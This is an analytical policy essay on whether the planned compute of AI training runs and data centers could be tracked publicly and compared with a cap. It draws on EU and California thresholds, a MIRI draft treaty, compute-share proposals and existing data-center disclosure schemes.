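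The one compute figure in the August post is OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors. If a model used 10²⁶ FLOP to produce attempts during RL, monitoring them would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP more, twice the EU's threshold. A list of runs would have to specify whether compute used for monitoring counts as training.

Voluntary disclosures are also selective. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that on November 30, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their companies' recent pauses in testing and releasing models while calling for stricter rules. A company can improve its reputation by announcing a pause, but it gains much less by telling competitors about an upcoming run.

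In September, OpenAI said that companies should have to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. As one early measure, it published how much its own researchers use coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day. This is useful information about a company's internal compute use, but it doesn't show what the company plans to train.

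### What a public list could include today

A public list of planned runs could include the names of the main developers and some of their data centers. It would rarely include dates or sizes. Two of OpenAI's runs in 2026 show how many entries would be blank:

| Entry | Delayed RL run | Main training run for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Not disclosed | Stargate in Texas, probably Abilene |
| Chips | Not disclosed | More than 100,000 |
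| Start | Unknown; restarted August 28 | By March 12, if Altman meant Astra |
| Length | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| FLOP | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; perhaps 2.6 × 10²⁶ to 2.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Public notice | August 18, while on hold | March at the earliest, after it had started |

The list would be more complete for past runs. When a developer publishes how many parameters a model has and how many tokens it was trained on, as Meta did for Llama 3.1, anyone can calculate the FLOP used to train it, but by then it is too late to stop the run or make it smaller.

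The Commission could disclose more about planned runs than anyone else. Developers must already send it estimates of training compute, so every quarter it could publish the number of notices and their combined FLOP without naming companies. If there were only a few notices, though, the total might reveal trade secrets. If two companies reported a combined 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the one that reported 2 × 10²⁶ could work out that the other planned 4 × 10²⁶. The Commission could reduce this problem by publishing a range or waiting a few months, but if it waited too long, the figures would cover finished runs instead of planned ones.

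## What limit could planned compute be measured against

If the European Commission published the combined FLOP of the training runs that companies plan, readers could not tell whether the total was too high. The Stockholm Environment Institute and its partners can make that judgment for fossil fuels because governments adopted temperature goals and IPCC scenarios show roughly how much coal, oil and gas each goal allows. Governments have adopted no comparable goal for AI and, as of early December 2026, do not appear to have agreed on any international limit on compute.

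### What governments and companies have agreed

In September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes passages from both governments' announcements, none of which contain a limit on training or chips.

President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen in November. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterward, he said the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according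 to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If it were put in writing, it would restrict how armed forces use AI but would not limit how much compute anyone builds.

A limit on compute also looks unlikely soon. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He had already rejected a slowdown in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that Amodei conceded the United States and China may not be able to reach a verifiable limit.

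The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September doesn't limit compute either. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* says the signers merely "believe" each company "should" adopt certain controls and audits. The only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards.

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should start. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea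 and said discussing perplexity could further the goals of the White House accord, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

Even if a perplexity limit were set at a specific number, it would be hard to compare with planned data centers. Two companies with the same chips can train models with different perplexity if one has better data or methods. An outsider would need to know about the data and methods to predict a model's perplexity, and companies rarely publish those details.

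### A draft agreement with numbers

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that advanced AI could cause human extinction, have proposed numerical limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains the text of an agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would halt progress toward artificial superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt could last for decades, and the researchers acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for it.

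| What the limit applies to | Amount | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | 10²² FLOP | The developer needs approval in advance, and inspectors monitor the run |
| Further training of an existing model | 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training run | 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| A cluster of chips | 16 H100-equivalents | The owner must keep the chips in a declared, monitored facility |

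The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is very low by current standards. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times that much compute to train in 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took 260 to 2,600 times the cap. By the researchers' count, 50 to 100 models had already exceeded the cap by mid-2025. Under the cap, people could keep using those models but not train them much further.

The chip limit doesn't restrict the size of a data center, so it is less strict than it looks. OpenAI could keep all of its roughly one million H100-equivalents in Abilene and continue serving customers with existing models, as long as inspectors could check what the chips were doing.

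### Why the researchers chose these limits

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute goes into it. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, so they use compute as a substitute. They also say that nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model.

They therefore started from the models of August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best at the time, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The researchers set their cap slightly below that. They didn't expect models trained with that much compute to be dangerous, and they wanted to leave a margin for better training methods. They call their numbers best guesses that need further study.

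The chip limit follows partly from the limits on runs. Sixteen H100s running at 50% of their peak 8-bit speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At that rate, they would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, so someone with a small undeclared cluster could do a modest run in secret. Reaching the prohibited size of 10²⁴ FLOP would take two years.

Cost and enforcement also influenced the choice of limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. The researchers think intelligence agencies could probably find a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

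An obvious way around the limit is to link several clusters of 15 chips. The draft counts chips as a single cluster if they are in the same place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. It also limits a cluster's total memory, which makes it harder to train a large model across many small sites.

### What governments would have to report

Within 120 days, each government would have to locate every cluster above the limit and bring it into a declared facility. The government would give the coalition's technical body a register of the location, type and number of chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving AI chips would need the technical body's approval, and governments would have to give the body 14 days' notice. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data center.

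Before any run above 10²² FLOP, a government would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. US and Chinese inspectors would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. They would check that the developer used only training methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model's abilities or behavior looked worrying.

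Inspectors could use cameras and measurements of power and network traffic to check the rest of a data center's work. They could also rerun some of the operator's declared jobs and compare the results. If they still couldn't tell whether the operator was breaking the rules, the chips would have to be switched off.

These reports would supply most of the missing information needed to list planned runs, including their size and location. But governments would send the reports to the coalition's technical body rather than publish them.

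### Limiting a share of compute

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's compute that it spends on making models more capable. This approach is less restrictive because it wouldn't ban large training runs or limit how many chips a company owns.

Each company would log the chip-hours that every job used, convert them to a common unit such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs into categories, including serving customers, checking for misuse, and research and development (R&D) that improves capabilities. The company would publish each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures. In the paper's hypothetical example, capabilities R&D takes 66% of compute without a slowdown and 20% with one.

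Under that 20% limit, a company with one million H100-equivalents could use 200,000 for capabilities R&D. If it planned to use 660,000, its compute gap would be 460,000 H100-equivalents, or 230% of the limit. The limit grows with the company's total compute, so if the company expanded to 3.3 million H100-equivalents, it could use 660,000 for capabilities R&D and still comply.

The categories are also open to dispute. Much of the work that makes models safer also makes them more useful, and Dean and Larsen would count such work as capabilities R&D. They admit there are many edge cases and that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that with further auditing the error could be about 6%.

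*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) notes that other plans of this kind often limit research compute to less than 20%. It suggests a milder first step, in which companies would commit 25% of compute to safety once models score 205 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

### Legal thresholds are not caps

Companies may exceed the compute thresholds in existing laws, such as 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California, if they meet extra duties.

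The US government is preparing a rule that would come closer to a limit. Companies would need a license to send AI chips to large data centers abroad if those sites could provide compute to companies from China or other restricted countries. The threshold would be 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H100s, according to UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Officials could refuse a license, but the rule would not cap the size of a data center that had one.

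A chart of planned runs above 10²⁵ FLOP would show which developers are likely to have legal duties in Europe. Calling the excess over that threshold a "compute gap" would be misleading, because a company can plan a run ten times as large as the threshold and still comply with the law.

### A trial calculation

The following calculation is illustrative, because no government has adopted the cap and no company has announced the run. Suppose a data center with one million H100-equivalents, about the size of Abilene, spends 90 days on a single training run at 30% utilization. Using Epoch AI's figure of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for an H100, the run would perform:

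1,000,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 7.776 million seconds = 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The draft agreement would allow 10²⁴ FLOP. The run would pass that limit in about 28 minutes and finish at more than 4,600 times the limit. In the terms used for the production gap, the run would be about 460,000% above its limit, compared with 120% for planned fossil fuel production.

The result depends heavily on the cap. Here the two legal thresholds stand in for caps only to show the effect:

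| Cap | Where the number comes from | Size of the run relative to the cap | Time to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI researchers' draft | 4,617 times | 28 minutes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act threshold | 462 times | 4.7 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California threshold | 46 times | 47 hours |

It also depends on how efficiently the chips work and how many of them the company assigns to the run. A share of 25% is realistic for a site this size, since Astra's run used about 100,000 chips, and Abilene now has about 400,000. With the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, the run would exceed it by these multiples:

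| Utilization | All chips used for the run | 25% used | 10% used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3,078 | 770 | 308 |
| 30% | 4,617 | 1,154 | 462 |
| 40% | 6,156 | 1,539 | 616 |

The highest figure in this table is 20 times the lowest, while moving the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ changes the result by a factor of 100. A campaigner and an AI company could agree on every fact about a data center and still publish very different gaps by choosing different caps. Even with the lowest compute figure in the table and the highest cap, the run would be about three times the cap.

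The numerical format matters less. This calculation counts 8-bit operations in full, as Scher and colleagues would. Training with 16-bit numbers would halve the chips' speed, and they would take 56 minutes to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

### A limit on runs is not a global total

The trial calculation assumes that the company uses all of the site's compute for one run. The same chips could instead complete more than 4,600 separate runs in 90 days, each just under 10²⁴ FLOP. The compute gap would be zero if inspectors approved all of those runs, or if the company spent the 90 days running existing models for customers. Outsiders usually couldn't tell which of these the company planned.

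The limit of 16 H100-equivalents doesn't solve this problem, because all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database are far above it and could still comply by accepting inspectors.

Measuring a gap in planned hardware would require a cap on the world's stock of chips. The draft agreement would let its governing council, initially the United States and China, limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, but it includes no number. If the council froze the stock at 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Epoch AI estimates companies had bought by the end of 2025, the five largest planned sites in Epoch's database would need about 16 million, leaving 4 million for everyone else. Anyone could then calculate the gap by adding up the chips needed for planned sites and comparing the total with the cap, much as the Production Gap Report adds up national production plans and projections.

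Another proposal would make the benchmark simpler. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers suggested a pause of perhaps ten years in making chips that can train frontier models. Manufacturers would instead make chips that can efficiently run existing models but not train new ones. *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, a Nautilus article by two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explains the plan. The limit on new training-capable chips would be zero, so every one that a company planned to buy would count toward the gap. Outsiders would still have to work out which chips a company intended to install, which is one of the least certain parts of Epoch AI's projections.

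### Why a carbon gap means more

Every tonne of carbon dioxide uses up part of the same carbon budget, whichever country's fuel it comes from, so it makes sense to add up planned production around the world and compare it with one limit.

Compute doesn't use up a budget the way carbon emissions do. When a training run ends, the chips can be used for something else. The finished model and what its developer learned remain, but the danger doesn't rise in proportion to the world's total FLOP. A thousand small models may together take as much compute to train as one large model without matching its capabilities.

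Delay also affects compute differently from coal. Carbon stays in the ground if a company never mines the coal, but a company that leaves its chips idle for a year loses that year of computing and can still start a large run as soon as the year ends. A pause in training gives researchers and governments time to prepare, which is what the MIRI researchers want from it, but it does not reduce a total as leaving coal unmined does.

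The same amount of compute can also be harmless or dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of misuse depends on the safeguards a developer builds and how it tests them. He has an interest in that argument because he runs a company that trains large models, but it is hard to deny that equally large runs can differ in risk.

Above all, nobody can convert an acceptable level of risk into an amount of compute, the way climate scientists convert a temperature limit into a carbon budget. If governments decided to accept a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe, nobody could tell them whether that meant a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP or 10²⁷ FLOP.

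A limit can still be useful without that kind of science behind it. Scher and colleagues point to arms control, where governments have often negotiated numerical limits. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of warships and required the major powers to scrap dozens of them. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. If governments negotiated a cap on compute, a compute gap would be more like a count of ships above a treaty limit than like a carbon gap. They have not yet done so, and a gap measured against 10²⁴ FLOP would compare companies' plans with four researchers' best guess at a limit.

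### Better algorithms make a fixed cap weaker

The MIRI researchers cite a 2024 estimate that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10²³ next year and 1.1 × 10²³ the year after. In a little over four years, it would take less than 10²² FLOP, so a developer could do the run without approval.

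The limit on unmonitored chips would also become less effective over time. To keep the same control over what people could train, governments would have to lower it from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and less than one after three. The researchers worry that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter. This is their main reason for proposing restrictions on AI research as well as on compute.

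These dates depend heavily on how fast the compute needed falls. If it fell by half each year, it would take more than six and a half years to go from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP. If it fell by a factor of five each year, it would take less than three. Progress is also uneven. By the same 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

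More recent figures for AI progress often measure something else. Fist, Khan and colleagues report in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI capabilities are doubling every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. These rates reflect developers' use of more compute as well as better methods, so they can't replace the threefold estimate.

If governments lowered the cap to keep pace with better methods, the compute gap would grow even if companies' plans stayed the same. If the cap fell by a factor of three a year, the run in the trial calculation would go from about 4,600 to almost 14,000 times the cap in one year. A tracker would have to report the effect of the lower cap separately, or readers would think companies had tripled their plans.

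### The case against compute thresholds

Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, would base limits on what AI can do. They suggest deciding in advance how much automation of AI research would pose a severe risk. If automation passed that level, the government would encourage companies to move resources away from the riskiest research. They want to restrict only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and they warn that a political backlash could lead to broad bans on data centers. They aren't certain that slowing AI progress would do more good than harm.

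A training cap is blunt by that standard, because it can stop a useful scientific model as easily as a dangerous one. The MIRI researchers respond partly by exempting activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. But officials would then have to judge what each large run was for, so the cap would lose some of its simplicity, which is one of its main attractions.

A cap on training can also miss capabilities that some models gain by using more compute to answer a user's question. A new approach to AI might need far fewer chips. Scher and colleagues accept both objections. They think their agreement would probably work if governments adopted it soon, but that delay could make it ineffective.

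Their best reply is that developers can estimate compute before a run starts. They can test a model's perplexity or its ability to do research only after at least some training. This is a big advantage for anyone who wants to track plans, even if compute is a worse measure of danger.

Defenders of thresholds also say that governments can revise them. Under the draft agreement, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. To keep up with a threefold improvement each year, the two governments would have to agree to lower the cap repeatedly. If either refused, developers could legally train more capable models every year without exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP, and the published compute gap would not show it.

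## Whether public tracking would help a campaign to limit AI

A campaign to limit AI could count planned compute even without a cap to compare it with. The count would help if plans became visible early enough to change, if compute were a fair guide to danger, and if someone could use the figures to change a decision. The benefits would also have to outweigh the side effects of AI companies, investors and rival governments reading the same figures.

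### Existing proposals

There is no known proposal for a direct AI counterpart to the Production Gap Report, so any claim about applying its method to compute is inferred from the fossil fuel case. People have proposed several registers of chips, data centers and models, but mostly for officials to use.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests an international registry of AI chips. Chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer of advanced chips, and auditors could check the records for missing chips. The paper also suggests that governments use public information about compute to forecast which companies and countries will matter in AI. It compares forecasting AI progress to the IPCC's work on climate scenarios, but it doesn't propose a regular report on planned compute.

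*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global compute supply registry for enforcement. The registry would be part of a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that could stop any training run above a threshold. One author belongs to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most powerful AI training. *OHGOOD*, a forum post, describes an organization that would record who owns AI chips.

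Other proposals are national. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that large compute providers report the location of their AI data centers to domestic regulators. *AI Model Registries* (2024) would have governments record the size, training data and compute of frontier models.

People who want public disclosure are usually more concerned about electricity and water than about limiting AI. *A Transparency-Based Approach to Regulating the Resource Footprint of U.S. Data Centers* (Agarwal and Beharry, 2025) proposes mandatory reports on both resources, with audits and a public database. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Federal Oversight and Transparency Mechanisms* calls for federal disclosure rules because data centers affect neighboring states too. *Information is Power* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation,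 argues that grid planners can't manage growing demand without figures for each facility. In a March letter, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley asked for mandatory annual reporting (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

A public report meant to build support for a limit on AI would combine these two kinds of proposal, with the purpose of the pause campaigners' registry and the openness that energy and water advocates want.

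### The cases compared

| Requirement | Fossil fuel production | Coal power plants | Data centers | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | National outlooks, often to 2030 or later | A public list of known proposals | Permits and satellite images, usually two to three years ahead | Occasional company statements |
| Unit | Tonnes of CO2-equivalent | Gigawatts | Gigawatts or H100-equivalents | FLOP |
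| Limit | Pathways for 1.5°C and 2°C | None in the list itself | No agreed limit | Legal thresholds, but no agreed cap |
| Audience | Governments, courts, investors | Lenders, permitting authorities, local groups | Councils, utilities, state regulators | Developers, the European Commission |

Opponents can use Global Energy Monitor's list of coal plants to challenge particular plants, even without a global limit. Campaigners could use a list of planned data centers in the same way.

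### How early plans become visible

Epoch AI found that construction at the sites in its first database took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach 1 GW of total facility power. The shortest time was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2.

A yearly report could miss the fastest projects. If researchers stop collecting data each August and publish in November, a data center that breaks ground in September 2026 and takes 12 months to build would open two months before the first edition that could list it as under construction. Updating the list twice a year, as Global Energy Monitor does for coal plants, would reduce this problem.

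A tracker that listed proposals would give more warning but would also include more projects that nobody builds. Axios reports that, as of February 2026, up to 11 GW of the data center capacity due to open that year had been announced but showed no sign of construction. Data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so most of that capacity would probably not open in 2026.

Power plants can provide another early sign. In *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, Martos (2026) counts 189 GW of gas-fired capacity that US developers plan to build to power data centers directly. That is about nine times the combined power of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, so developers will probably build much less. In the same analysis, Global Energy Monitor (2026) found that nearly a quarter of the gas projects for data centers had no start year and more than half had no named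 turbine or engine manufacturer. Turbines are scarce, so a turbine order is better evidence of a developer's intent to build than an announcement is.

A campaign that tracked permits and power plants could learn about many large sites in time to oppose them, but it would still learn about most training runs too late to do so.

### What compute reveals about danger

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes compute as a good rough guide to risk for general-purpose frontier models, but not for some narrower abilities. A specialized biology model, for example, could be dangerous without needing much compute.

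Al Ramiah and colleagues still prefer a compute limit, because tests of a model's abilities can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. They would lower the limit when tests showed that a new model matched the previous best with less compute.

Planned data centers are a less direct guide, since much of their compute may go to inference. A tracker could partly address this by showing which sites could host the largest training runs. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that if trends continued, the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Of the five largest planned sites, Fairwater Wisconsin, Stargate New Mexico and Meta Hyperion would be big enough for such a run when complete, but New Carlisle and Colossus 2 would not.

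Such a list couldn't show what a company would do with a site, but readers would learn more about the potential for dangerous training from it than from a worldwide total of gigawatts.

### Who could act on the figures

Outside monitoring has already changed one AI company's behavior. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Elon Musk's company, then called xAI, had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis. By April 2025, photographs from a specially arranged flight showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

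The photographs were useful because the permit limited the number of turbines and the authorities could enforce that limit. But the site stayed open, and outsiders would find it much harder to prove a violation if a permit limited chips.

A campaign could also give councils and state regulators early information about a project, but a national total of planned compute would rarely be relevant to their decisions.

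Some people in the industry might also use the figures. Supporters of the July 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and those who agreed with Dario Amodei's September call for a slowdown, would probably want to know whether companies are slowing down. If companies adopted the common limits that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed in November, each would want evidence that the others were holding back too.

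Because of these calls and pledges, a report on planned compute would have interested readers, but no agreement yet requires a company to change its plans when the published total rises. The auditors that companies agreed to hire under the White House accord could become more important readers if the companies let them compare planned compute with promises to slow down. For now, a report would help more with persuading people to adopt a limit than with enforcing one.

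### Rivalry and investment

During the Cold War, mistaken estimates of Soviet missile strength created political pressure in the United States to build more missiles. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* uses this "missile gap" to warn that secrecy about large investments in compute could lead rival countries to invest more. It argues that transparency can reduce suspicion, but acknowledges that it could sometimes make a race worse.

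A public tracker could lead to another mistake like the missile gap if its estimates were wrong. Epoch AI's database may cover between 30% and 78% of the world's AI compute, so a politician who wanted more spending could choose an alarming estimate of a rival country's compute and still cite a respectable source.

People who don't want to restrict AI already want this information. The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite monitoring to governments for "competition analysis" and says AI companies can use it to follow their competitors. SemiAnalysis sells its data center model to companies for forecasting and business intelligence. Utilities planning grid connections and investors modeling AI demand currently rely on estimates, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), so better figures could also help companies build faster.

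None of these examples shows that a tracker caused anyone to build more. Large companies and investors can already buy detailed data, so they would probably learn less from a free report than the public would. A campaign could reduce the remaining risk by giving ranges and not ranking companies or countries, although a less dramatic report would attract less attention.

### Security concerns

The AI Now Institute reports that developers object that disclosure could help competitors, threaten national security or affect negotiations over tax incentives. In Texas, developers were open to publishing their audit answers for only six projects. A senior official at the grid operator ERCOT said worries about revealing exact locations might be part of the reason, according to KEDT.

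The security argument against publishing only locations is weak. Analysys Mason's *Data centre database* (2026) already offers customers street locations, construction status, planned launch dates and power capacity where these are publicly available. Someone planning an attack could buy the data or look up a building permit. A national total would need only each project's county, although neighbors would still want the address.

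The argument is stronger for chip counts and training plans. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that a regulator's collection of such reports would be a "uniquely attractive target" for spies. The reports might reveal how to improve a model, and an employee who left the regulator for a competitor could take valuable knowledge along. A tracker that used only public sources would avoid most of this risk but lack the most useful details.

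### Partial coverage and distrust

Incomplete data can make open countries look worse than secretive ones. Suppose two countries each plan 10 GW of data centers, but researchers find 9 GW in the open country and 3 GW in the secretive one. Politicians in the open country could reasonably complain about the published totals, and developers might prefer to build where officials keep permits secret.

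Researchers could publish an estimate of what they missed in each country. But the adjustments would be largest for the countries they knew least about, and the estimate for a secretive country might be little more than a guess.

Readers may also distrust a count from a campaign. The Global Registry of Fossil Fuels has this problem because a treaty campaign started it, and a compute registry run by PauseAI would have it too. The best response is to publish the evidence for every entry so that opponents can check it.

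Companies' claims also need checking. On April 21, 2025, the developer Khazna said the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with a satellite image from April 3 that showed unfinished foundations. The steelwork was only nearing completion in August, although Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Other researchers can check the images themselves, which they can't do with an unsupported figure from a company or a campaigner.

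### Tracking is not verification

A treaty on compute would need confidential declarations and inspections, like those in the MIRI researchers' draft. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes chips that could keep tamper-resistant logs of their activity. A developer could then show an inspector how much compute a training run used without handing over the model. Nuclear inspectors similarly confirm that a warhead has certain properties without learning its design.

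Al Ramiah and colleagues compare control of compute to taxation, in which a government sets the rates, employers withhold the money and auditors look for evasion. Public tracking could help with the auditing but couldn't replace it.

Public tracking would be most useful for finding sites that a government had not declared. If a government declared 38 large data centers and public researchers had found 40, inspectors could ask about the other two. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has a team that analyzes satellite images for nuclear inspections. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, another forum post, suggests that future treaty monitors could detect hidden data centers and training runs. It also mentions a project that uses Ukraine's public procurement website to estimate the country's compute.

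A campaign's public tracker couldn't prove that a country was complying, though. Researchers can miss small sites, and a determined government could put a data center underground at extra cost.

### An independent annual report

Epoch AI, a university, or a group of institutes like the one behind the Production Gap Report could produce an independent report on planned compute without a new law. Harvard researchers have already assembled a dataset of 403 large US data centers from satellite images and industry research, according to WVTF's *Study reveals just how much energy Virginia’s data centers use* (2026). They estimated electricity use for a past year, so a report on plans would need to add sites that have not opened yet.

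The report could show planned power and compute, likely opening dates, and the sites able to host the largest runs. It could include very little about planned training runs, and developers could refuse to answer questions. The publisher would also need funding independent of AI companies and of any campaign against them.

### Mandatory public notices

A law could require companies to publish a notice before they build a large data center or start a large training run. State utility or environmental regulators could manage the notices for data centers, and the European Commission's AI Office could manage those for training runs by companies with duties under the AI Act. A data center notice could name the owner and give the planned power, chips and opening date. A training run notice could give the expected start date and a range for the FLOP it will use.

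Parts of such a system already exist in the United States, but their purpose is to address the power supply. The federal energy regulator has approved a plan for utilities to report customers using at least 50 MW to a register of large loads, as 商傳媒 reports in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). On December 1, Congress passed a bill that would add computing sites to the federal electricity survey Form 861. It is unclear whether the public will see individual entries in either the register or the survey.

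Mandatory notices would give a campaign the most useful information, because they would cover companies that prefer secrecy and would arrive before construction. Companies would probably resist them. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) found that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had proposed keeping all information about individual data centers confidential. The European Commission added their text to its energy reporting rules almost word for word. In May, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to remove the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

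Public notices of runs would be harder to justify than notices of buildings. Announcing a large run months in advance would help a company's competitors plan theirs, and some companies might report one large run as several smaller ones to stay below the threshold.

### Confidential reports with published totals

Governments could instead collect reports in confidence and publish only totals. Texas comes closest to doing this for planned sites. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) reports that the audit covers 247 projects requesting at least 75 MW and 214 requesting between 25 and 75 MW. ERCOT said it might publish combined results, which could show how much power and water the projects are expected to use. Campaigners couldn't tell from those results which projects to oppose.

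The federal government is preparing a similar survey of existing data centers. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026) told Warren in April that it planned a mandatory national survey after voluntary trials. In November it proposed a survey of sites with at least 1 MW of IT capacity and expected about 1,400 responses a year. Voltgrid News reports that the notice doesn't specify whether companies would have to respond. The EIA would publish only totals, and the data would cover the previous year. To measure planned compute, the EIA would also have to ask companies how much capacity they expect to add each year and which AI chips they expect to install.

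Confidentiality doesn't guarantee that companies report. Only about 770 data centers, 36% of those eligible, have reported under the Commission's confidential system, and the Commission considers only 80% of their data accurate and reliable. According to Schmidt and Joyner, sources close to the Commission say it fears operators would stop reporting if it published data on individual sites. The Texas audit, which was tied to approvals, had a much higher response rate than the Commission's system.

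Totals would suit training runs better than buildings, because neighbors can see a data center being built anyway and have a strong claim to know what it is. Outside researchers could start an independent report before governments adopted either system, and later use it to check official totals. If regulators reported 30 GW of planned data centers and the researchers had found 45 GW, legislators could ask the regulators to explain the difference.
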